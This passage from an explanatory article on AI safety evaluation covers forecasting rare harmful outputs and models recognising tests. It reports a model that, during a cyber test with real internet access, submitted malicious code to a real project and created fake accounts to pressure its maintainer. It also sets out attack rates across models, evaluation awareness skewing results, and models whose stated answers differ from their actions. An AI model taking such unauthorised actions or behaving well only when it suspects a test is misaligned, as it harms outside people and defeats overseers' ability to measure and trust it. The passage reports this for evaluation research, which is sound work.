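|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts was too low in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

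They also had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each prompt 100 to 500 times and counted the harmful replies. In this test, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would get a harmful reply more than half the time. Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate each prompt's risk before making a similar forecast.

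The forecasts rest on strong assumptions. The test prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use, and nobody may adapt their prompts to the model. The experiments also extended the forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas real use involves billions of prompts. The method further assumes that the worst prompts in the sample expose the same kinds of weakness as the worst ones to come, only less severely. If one prompt in 100,000 exposes a quite different weakness, as a maze that needs a key does, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no such prompt, and the forecast will then miss that weakness.

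Jones and colleagues compare their forecasting method with searching for failures directly. A search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss common ones if it looks in the wrong place or gets stuck. Forecasting avoids these errors, but only for the kinds of prompts it has sampled, so it makes sense to use both.

### Tests that the model recognises

Even a perfect sample of prompts can give misleading results if the model notices that it is being tested. Current language models sometimes reason about whether their situation is real, and this can change how they behave.

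UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations.

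To find out whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used an automated pipeline to generate 100 simulated scenarios of the same type. In each one, a model works on a cybersecurity task, and the test records whether it attacks someone outside the task. The table shows how often each model got as far as trying to deliver malicious code:

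| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 looked much safer, but they also suspected much more often that the scenario was an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

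A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and that recognition is the only difference between tests and real use. If the model attacks in 1% of test runs, its attack rate in real use would be:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Attack rate in real use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

A measured rate of 0% is compatible with any real rate if the model recognises every test. Generating more scenarios doesn't help if they all share the same signs of being tests. A low rate also doesn't always mean restraint. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

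Recognition can also raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, which makes its 32% rate hard to interpret. This explanation is less plausible for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident in a simulation and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

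Asking a model questions does not reliably show how it will act. With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, and then kept attacking when it resumed the task. Most of the other models in this experiment showed a similar mismatch between their answers and their actions.

Recognition becomes a bigger problem if developers also train on generated scenarios. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only when a situation looks like a test would earn the same reward, just as the cheese-seeking and corner-seeking mice did. Telling them apart would take scenarios that the model mistakes for real work, which a generator can't supply if all its scenarios look artificial. The experiments with Claude and GPT models show that generated scenarios contain telltale signs a model could learn from, but not that training has taught models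 to behave well only when they see those signs.

The obvious remedy is to make scenarios more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues built scenarios that the models they tested could not reliably distinguish from real use. Newer models may soon be able to tell the difference, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that suspicion of being in a simulation increased from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and again to GPT-6 Astra.
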